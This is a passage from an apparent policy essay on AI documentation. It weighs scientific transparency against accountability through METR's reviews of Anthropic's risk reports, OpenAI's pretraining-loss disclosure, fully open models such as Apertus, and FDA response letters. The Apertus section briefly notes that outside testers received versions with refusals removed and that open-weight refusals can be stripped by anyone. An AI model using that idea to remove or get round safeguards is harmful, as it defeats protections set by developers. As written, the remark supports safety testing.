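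Anthropic had set itself a threshold for the pace of research of "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The public report put the company below it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised the report as saying that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quoted Anthropic's warning that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

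According to Brinsa's account of METR's findings, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that calling this roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two.

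A reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic had not reached its threshold, but would not have known whether the speed-up was 1.2 or 1.9. The private report would have led the same reader to conclude that the company was at the threshold, within a margin of error much larger than the remaining gap. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold, which is what somebody deciding whether to question the company would most need to know.

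In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, almost four months later. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it once made in more than seven months.

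Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold. The threshold covers both observed and expected speed-ups, and Anthropic based its statement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic therefore did not concede that the August report had been wrong. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could also have reached it through its own forecasts. Investors can sue over materially false statements in such a filing, which gives it a more demanding audience than a risk report has.

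The threshold is open to interpretation. If it counts only the speed-up caused by AI, Anthropic is at about 1.8 by METR's central figures, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 2 is 0.8. If it counts all progress since before AI began to help, the figure could be above 2, because AI was probably already helping a little during the period METR used for comparison. Mowshowitz found the threshold's latest wording harder to parse than the previous version. If a company publishes only "not yet", readers can't tell which interpretation it used.

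### How METR's terms changed

METR could report these problems because of the terms on which it worked, and those terms had changed considerably during 2026.

| Work | Control over publication | Company's right to redact | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, published in May | Companies could not veto the joint report, but could leave silently before approving any of their information for it | Any non-public information about the company | METR noted them only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
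| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, published in October | Anthropic could veto it | Any part of the review | METR stated that there were none |
| Assessment of the pace of research, published in November | METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Any non-public information | METR could say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed |

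The pilot led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information, and then approved what METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, not for approval.

Allowing companies to withdraw silently was a serious weakness. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings were embarrassing, the published report would have looked the same. Readers therefore could not tell whether any company had withdrawn, or treat the four in the report as a fair sample.

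METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it said that this had affected which redactions it opposed. It also said that in some cases it had left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but said that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

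The October review was smaller and followed older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text, but readers know this only because Anthropic let METR publish.

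Under the approach METR set out on 14 October, a company can still remove private information, but METR can disclose the removal and say whether the findings depend on the missing passages. This is a real improvement for the public, who can't ask about an omission they don't know exists. It helps researchers much less, because they learn that a piece of evidence was important but still can't analyse it.

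### OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss

OpenAI published its own evidence on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that companies should use pretraining loss to compare their progress and develop shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

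Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen, so lower is better. For a test text of N tokens, the usual formula is:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave token i before seeing it, and the sum runs over the whole text. The loss is also called log-perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used the formula above, these models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

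In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines to the results over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

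METR didn't need special access to OpenAI for this calculation, and anyone who disagreed with it could fit different lines. Another LessWrong writer, gw, quickly proposed a different explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. It might have solved that problem in early 2026, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. In that case, AI could have contributed little. gw thought that METR should have included this possibility and that its graph would mislead people who read no further.

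The loss record can't settle that dispute, because it shows when the models improved but not why. To tell the explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how much computing power and data went into each model, and how much of the research was done by AI.

The sevenfold figure also doesn't mean that OpenAI progressed faster than Anthropic, whose speed-up was twofold. Each 0.1 fall in loss need not bring the same gain in ability, and the loss doesn't reflect the later stage of training by trial and error. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from that later training.

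METR soon found that OpenAI's loss had broken its earlier trend while two indices of capability had not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December that tries to explain the difference. One hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. METR described the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. It could publish a hypothesis within two weeks partly because the loss data were already public.

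OpenAI still chose the measure, the models, the test text and when to publish, and it can stop publishing at any time. The test text comes from private code, so other companies can't run their models on it, and outsiders can't confirm that none of it leaked into the training data. OpenAI's choice of loss as the measure gave a more dramatic picture than the capability indices, which showed no comparable break. A company that wanted to look slower could have published accurate figures for those indices instead.

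The disclosure did prompt a competitor to respond. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He noted that companies rarely share such data and said he was responding in kind. He supported shared measures but warned that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development. One drawback, as Lorica describes it, is that such a limit would give companies an incentive to get more from the later stage of training, which has safety problems of its own.

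### When an outside verdict is enough

Kaplan's reply came a month after Anthropic had redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors. That evidence may or may not have included the curve. Anthropic has a much better case for withholding techniques than for withholding results. Competitors can see from a loss curve how far a company has got, but an account of which techniques made its research faster could show them how to catch up, which might increase the risk METR was investigating.

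Someone outside the company has to review the techniques it withholds from the public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in her own name, accepts that outsiders generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks outsiders should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. She therefore argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other companies can copy good practices, independent scientists can contribute, and readers can distinguish competent evaluators from those that are friendly to the companies they evaluate.

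For some claims, readers need only trust that the evaluator is honest. METR's account of the private August report, for example, mainly describes what Anthropic wrote, and a second reader with the same pages could confirm it. The attestations that STREAM accepts work best for facts of this kind.

METR's verdict on the claim that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up is an informed opinion. Another competent team could arrive at 40% from the same fifteen interviews and ambiguous measurements, and neither METR's staff nor Anthropic's were unanimous about the pace or its causes. A regulator could use the verdict as a reason to investigate, but a scientist could not treat it as an established result.

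Readers also need to know exactly what an evaluator has endorsed, as an earlier review shows. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate to establish it. The survey of Anthropic's staff was small, and the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed mainly because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. A headline reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have left out most of METR's findings.

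The same report relied substantially on private evidence. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Outside readers can therefore support a company's conclusion without approving its secrecy, and should say whether they are endorsing one or both.

The evaluator's independence matters as well. METR took no payment from Anthropic and could publish conclusions that the company might dislike, as it did about the August report. But Anthropic invited METR, could decline its requests for information and can choose another evaluator next time. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is talking to other organisations. If several evaluators saw the same evidence and reached conclusions separately, readers could at least see whether they agreed.

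Anthropic could reply that stricter terms would have produced less information. If its only choices had been to publish everything or refuse access, it might have refused, and the public would not have learned about the private August estimate. This reply is probably right while access is voluntary. It justifies accepting METR's verdict as the best available, but not treating it as equal to public evidence.

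Accountability also allows for an option between publication and a private reading by an invited evaluator. In Bovens's terms, METR can question a company and judge its answers, but it can impose few consequences beyond bad publicity. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then demand the unredacted assessment and question the people behind it, without revealing the details to competitors. They would need technical advisers to understand it, and researchers elsewhere still could not check METR's analysis.

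## Whether either purpose can be served without the other

Most of the documents described so far serve one purpose better than the other. Two imaginary cases help show whether either purpose can be served entirely without the other.

Suppose a model tells people with kidney disease that a common painkiller is safe for them, and some fall ill. In one case, the developer has published the model with all its training data, code and test logs, but nobody has to answer for the harm. In another, the developer has given a regulator everything it knows and obeys the regulator's rulings, but no outside researcher can repeat the developer's tests.

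| Question | Open release | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Who can repeat a test? | Anyone with the skill and the computers | At most the regulator |
| Who can demand an explanation? | Nobody | The regulator |
| Who can impose consequences? | Nobody | The regulator |
| Who might find a mistake in the tests? | Any researcher | The developer or the regulator |
| What does the public learn? | Everything, in technical form | That the regulator approved or rejected the model |

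With the open release, a researcher could search the training data, find the web pages behind the bad advice and warn everyone else who had trained on them. This would give the patients strong evidence, but they would have nowhere to take it. With the confidential file, the regulator could make the developer withdraw the model and compensate the patients. But any other companies that had trained on the same pages would not learn the cause unless the regulator told them.

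### Fully open research models

Some research models disclose nearly as much as the open release. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from a group led by two Swiss public universities and a supercomputing centre. The group has published the weights, versions saved during training, the datasets, the code and the charter of principles that guided the models' behaviour. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release, with a saved version from every major stage of training.

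Xu and colleagues are frank about their models' faults. On one test of short factual questions, the smaller model answered 71.5% falsely and 15.2% correctly, and declined to answer the rest. Someone harmed by a false answer could cite these figures, but would have trouble using them against the developers. The group released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which disclaims warranties and most liability as far as the law allows. People who download a model must also commit to an acceptable use policy.

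EU law lets developers partly substitute openness for answering to a regulator, through a documentation exemption for open-source models below the systemic-risk level. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token puts the larger Apertus model's training at about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵.

Apertus is an imperfect example of open release because its makers, which are public institutions under Swiss law, withheld some material. Xu and colleagues say that readers can trace every claim in their report to published material, except for the criteria for their manual tests of weapons and child abuse risks. They withheld these because the criteria could help malicious people. Instead, the group gave outside testers early access to the model, including versions with the refusals removed, since anyone can remove a model's refusals once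 its weights are public. The group's own review is available on request. Even with a fully open model, most people have to rely on someone else's check of the most dangerous abilities.

They often have to do so for ordinary results as well, because checking can be expensive. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that most research groups could not afford to retrain the larger OLMo models, another fully open family. The larger Apertus model's latest round of pretraining alone covered 2 trillion tokens. A laboratory with eight of the same chips would need about 11 years to repeat that round at about 710 tokens per second per chip, the highest average speed Xu and colleagues report for the model's main training phases. Researchers can do cheaper checks, such as searching the training data for test questions or comparing saved versions to see when a bad behaviour appeared.

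### Confidential drug files

Drug approval is a reasonable approximation of the confidential file. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States sends its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and much of the material stays confidential. If the agency's scientists examine the data and find the case inadequate, the FDA sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it will not approve the application as it stands. The company therefore has to answer to experts who can keep its product off the market. The system is less closed than the imaginary one, because companies also publish many of their trials in journals.

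People disagree about how much of these letters outsiders should see. The FDA had been publishing the letters soon after sending them, but it paused in April 2026 after a petition from the law firm Covington & Burling, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a guest column by the president of a non-profit. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the disclosures still appeared to be on hold in November. The title of the FDA's October roadmap, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), suggests that the agency still favours openness in principle.

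Eva Temkin, a lawyer at another firm, thinks publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations and the law on how US agencies must act. She also thinks it could hinder the agency's discussions with companies, according to RAPS's *Expert*, a news report from June 2026. The second concern would apply equally to AI developers and their regulators.

A published letter explaining why the FDA had refused a drug would let outsiders judge whether the FDA was doing its job, even though it would not let a researcher repeat the drug trial.

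### Whether accountability depends on science

There is an argument that public accountability can't work without some scientific transparency:

1. To hold a developer to account for what it says about its model, a forum has to judge whether the statement is true.
2. The forum can judge this only if someone competent can check the evidence.
3. Checking the evidence takes details that researchers need, such as the number of questions and the scoring rule.

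Therefore accountability for statements about a model requires some scientific transparency.

Suppose a developer promises that at most 2 in 1,000 conversations will contain dangerous advice, and reports a rate of 1 in 1,000. If it found one dangerous conversation in a test of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's formula) runs from about 0.2 to 5.6 in 1,000, so the developer may well have broken its promise. If it found 100 in a test of 100,000, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2 in 1,000, and it has almost certainly kept its promise, provided that the test conversations resemble real ones. A legislator who sees only "1 in 1,000" can't distinguish the two cases, so the size of the test matters to legislators as well as to specialists.

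The argument applies only to statements about the model. A court can establish from dates and emails that a company missed a deadline or that a manager ignored a warning, without anyone rerunning a test. But a developer accused of releasing a dangerous model will usually reply that it tested the model and found it safe, and the court then needs someone to check that claim.

One reply is that the forum can delegate the checking. The FDA's scientists check drug trials in private, and METR did something similar when it assessed the pace of research at Anthropic. The public can then hold a company to account without seeing the technical evidence.

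This reply is correct, but it only changes who receives the details; someone still needs them. If the regulator in the imaginary case employs scientists who can rerun the developer's tests, the confidential file provides a limited form of scientific transparency to a single reader. If the regulator employs only lawyers, it can still ask questions, pass judgement and impose fines, which meets every part of Bovens's definition, but its rulings would rest on test results that nobody outside the company had checked.

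When checking is delegated, people also need a way to know that the checker did its job. A second body could review the first, but someone would then have to review the second. In practice, people eventually either trust a checker or see enough of its reasoning to judge it for themselves. Publishing the FDA's letters would let people judge the agency's reasoning without revealing the companies' full data.

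Several teams are also more likely to catch a flaw than one. If one competent team has a 20% chance of overlooking a flaw, three such teams working independently have a 0.8% chance of all overlooking it (0.2³). Real teams have similar training and use similar methods, so the actual gain would be smaller. It is still a reason to publish evidence where it is safe, even if a single confidential reader would be enough to make accountability possible.

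### Answering to other researchers

Science could in turn depend on accountability. Bovens includes an actor's peers among the forums that can hold the actor to account, and researchers who submit a paper have to answer to their peers. Reviewers can question the researchers, judge the work and reject it.

The NeurIPS conference requires authors to disclose whether they have been transparent, but generally doesn't require them to be. Its checklist, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes, asks whether they have provided their data and code with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. Authors may answer "No", and reviewers can't reject a paper merely because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

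Researchers also accept responsibility more broadly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, discloses that its authors used AI tools to write code, manage experiments and draft the text. They say that their checks could have missed errors and that they remain responsible for the methods, results and statements. They have therefore agreed to answer for any false result a reader finds.

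Even the open release would therefore involve some accountability. If its test logs turned out to be fake, other researchers could expose the developers and refuse to work with them. But those researchers would be judging whether the results were true. They couldn't compensate the patients, and they might not see it as their job to ask whether the developers should have released the model.

Scientific transparency has a purpose beyond accountability to a professional forum. A researcher who uses the Apertus data to train a better speech recogniser is not judging anyone's conduct, and the data would be just as useful if its creators could no longer be held to account.

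### Replicating the claim as well as the score

Kou (2024), in *From Model Performance to Claim*, observes that people discuss replication as a matter of science and accountability as a matter of ethics, although both rely on transparency. To connect the two, he proposes judging a study by whether other researchers would make the same claims, not only by whether they get the same scores. He calls this standard "claim replicability" and the usual one "model performance replicability".

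Papers often make what Kou calls social claims, such as that a model will save work or make decisions fairer, with little support. In an analysis Kou cites, only two of 100 machine learning papers from leading conferences mentioned possible negative effects. Yet a hospital or court that adopts a model probably does so because of such a claim, since an accuracy of 90% means little to a non-specialist without an explanation of its practical use.

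Kou gives two hypothetical examples to show that a second team can confirm a model's score without confirming the researchers' claims about its benefits, or the reverse. In the first, researchers say that their misinformation detector is 95% accurate, better than any rival, and that it significantly reduces human moderators' work because it explains its decisions. Another team measures an accuracy of only 85% but finds that the detector still saves moderators time, though less than before, so the claim about workload holds even though the claim about accuracy does not. In the second, researchers say that their university admissions model is equally accurate across racial groups and that using it would make admissions fairer. Another team confirms the equal accuracy, but Kou thinks the claim about fairness still fails, because equal accuracy may not produce a fair outcome and could even be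 counterproductive.

The same distinction applies to model reports. An outside team could reproduce a virology score exactly and still reject the company's claim that the model needs no stronger safeguards. If developers had to list each claim with its evidence, as Kou recommends for papers, the list would help researchers test the claims and regulators question the company about them.

Kou also argues that this standard makes it easier to say who is responsible. Many people and companies may contribute to a harmful product, but researchers choose the wording of their own papers. They can leave out a claim they can't support, or state the conditions under which it holds. He separates accountability from blame. Researchers may have to explain a false claim without deserving blame for it, because bold but mistaken ideas can be useful to other experts. He would apply the strictest standard to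 claims that reach the public, because the public is less able to judge them.

Kou's examples also show that two competent teams could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether they had replicated a claim. If the detector's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, its mistakes triple, from 50 to 150 in every 1,000 posts. Whether it still "significantly" reduces the workload depends on how long moderators take to correct each mistake and how large a saving counts as significant. The fairness example is harder still, because people disagree about what fairness is. Authors can reduce such disagreements by defining their terms in advance, and Kou advises them to avoid vague words such as "benefit" and "improvement".

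A developer could also avoid responsibility by claiming less, since a developer that says nothing about safety has made no safety claim for anyone to test. Claim replicability therefore works best where a law or something else forces developers to state their conclusions. It also doesn't cover conduct that involves no claim, such as releasing a model without testing it.

So far, nothing enforces the proposal. Kou quotes Bovens's definition and concedes that the consequences are clear only between researchers and their reviewers. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) later found that no mechanism yet existed to hold mainstream machine learning researchers to account when the promised benefits of their work fail to appear. They suggest that one reason is a belief that researchers should build accurate models, share the code and leave social questions to others. They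 reject this division of labour, partly because machine learning often moves from a paper to a product much faster than medicine does. It is reasonable to expect a theorist to know less about hospitals than a doctor does, but theorists don't have to make claims about hospitals that they lack the knowledge to support.

### Readers who fit neither purpose

Another objection to the argument for two purposes is that documentation has more than two. Its readers also include the developer's customers, the people affected by an AI system's decisions, and the developer's own staff.

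Micheli and colleagues' European review of 36 documentation methods supports this objection. It identifies nine types of reader, including auditors, the staff who manage a company's data, and people whose data a system uses, and it sorts the methods by six main concerns. A count of its entries shows that only two methods are listed under both accountability and reproducibility, and 11 are listed under neither. Of those 11, nine are listed under ethics, one under data quality and one under making datasets easier to find.

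These counts probably understate how often the two purposes matter, because the review records only main concerns. It lists datasheets under ethics alone, for example, although Gebru and colleagues also hoped to improve accountability and reproducibility.

The fullest study of documentation inside companies is *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit that works on civil rights and technology. Winecoff and Bogen analysed 37 proposed formats and 22 studies with evidence about their use. They identified four ways documentation might help: explaining how to use a system responsibly, helping teams work together, prompting developers to think about ethics, and improving development and oversight in general. They caution that little direct evidence shows documentation improves outcomes.

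Some of these readers do have one of the two purposes. Someone whose loan application was rejected by an AI system wants to know why and how to challenge the decision, which is a question of accountability. Such people may need a lawyer or a campaign group to read the document for them. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen cite, a significant proportion of non-technical staff could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

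Documentation also serves a third purpose, informed use by customers. A company that wants to build on a model has to know whether the licence allows it, which uses the developer tested and what safeguards to add. Winecoff and Bogen describe how a team could train a model on a dataset and then discover that company policy forbids using that data. A document that prevented this would save months of work without helping anyone to check a result or judge the developer. In the report version of their study, Winecoff and Bogen write that long technical reports suit researchers, while the documentation the EU requires is meant for policymakers and will probably lack practical details for companies that build on a model. EU law already treats informed use as a separate purpose by giving customers their own set of information.

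The developer's staff use documentation for several purposes. An engineer who reruns an old test needs the same settings as an outside researcher, and a manager who asks why a colleague approved a release is holding someone to account within the company. But staff also use documents to train new employees and to find existing datasets instead of rebuilding them, which is closer to how a customer uses them.

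Ethical reflection fits the argument least well, because the argument starts from what a reader will do with a document and reflection doesn't require a reader. A developer who fills in a datasheet may realise that nobody asked the people in the data for consent, and can fix this even if no one opens the datasheet. For this reason, some experts want people to write documentation by hand even where software could fill it in. Reflection is best understood as a way documentation can reduce risk through its author. The evidence for it is modest. In another study that Winecoff and Bogen describe, practitioners who had a dataset's documentation were more likely to raise ethical problems unprompted, but those without it often noticed similar problems once a researcher asked. Both groups struggled to decide what to do about the problems.

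The objection therefore shows that documentation has more than two purposes. It weakens the claim that purpose should determine content less, since customers and staff need different information from researchers and the public. There is also a good reason to concentrate on researchers and the public. Customers can refuse to buy a model without adequate documentation, and staff can ask a colleague. Outside researchers and the public usually have no such relationship with the developer, so they depend much more on what it publishes or what a regulator can obtain for them.

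The two purposes can also conflict within one document. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that staff may avoid recording possible harms because the record could cause legal or public relations trouble if outsiders saw it. A developer could encourage candour by keeping a private record and publishing a separate account. But regulators and courts would then need a way to obtain the private record, and staff would again have some reason to be cautious about what they wrote.
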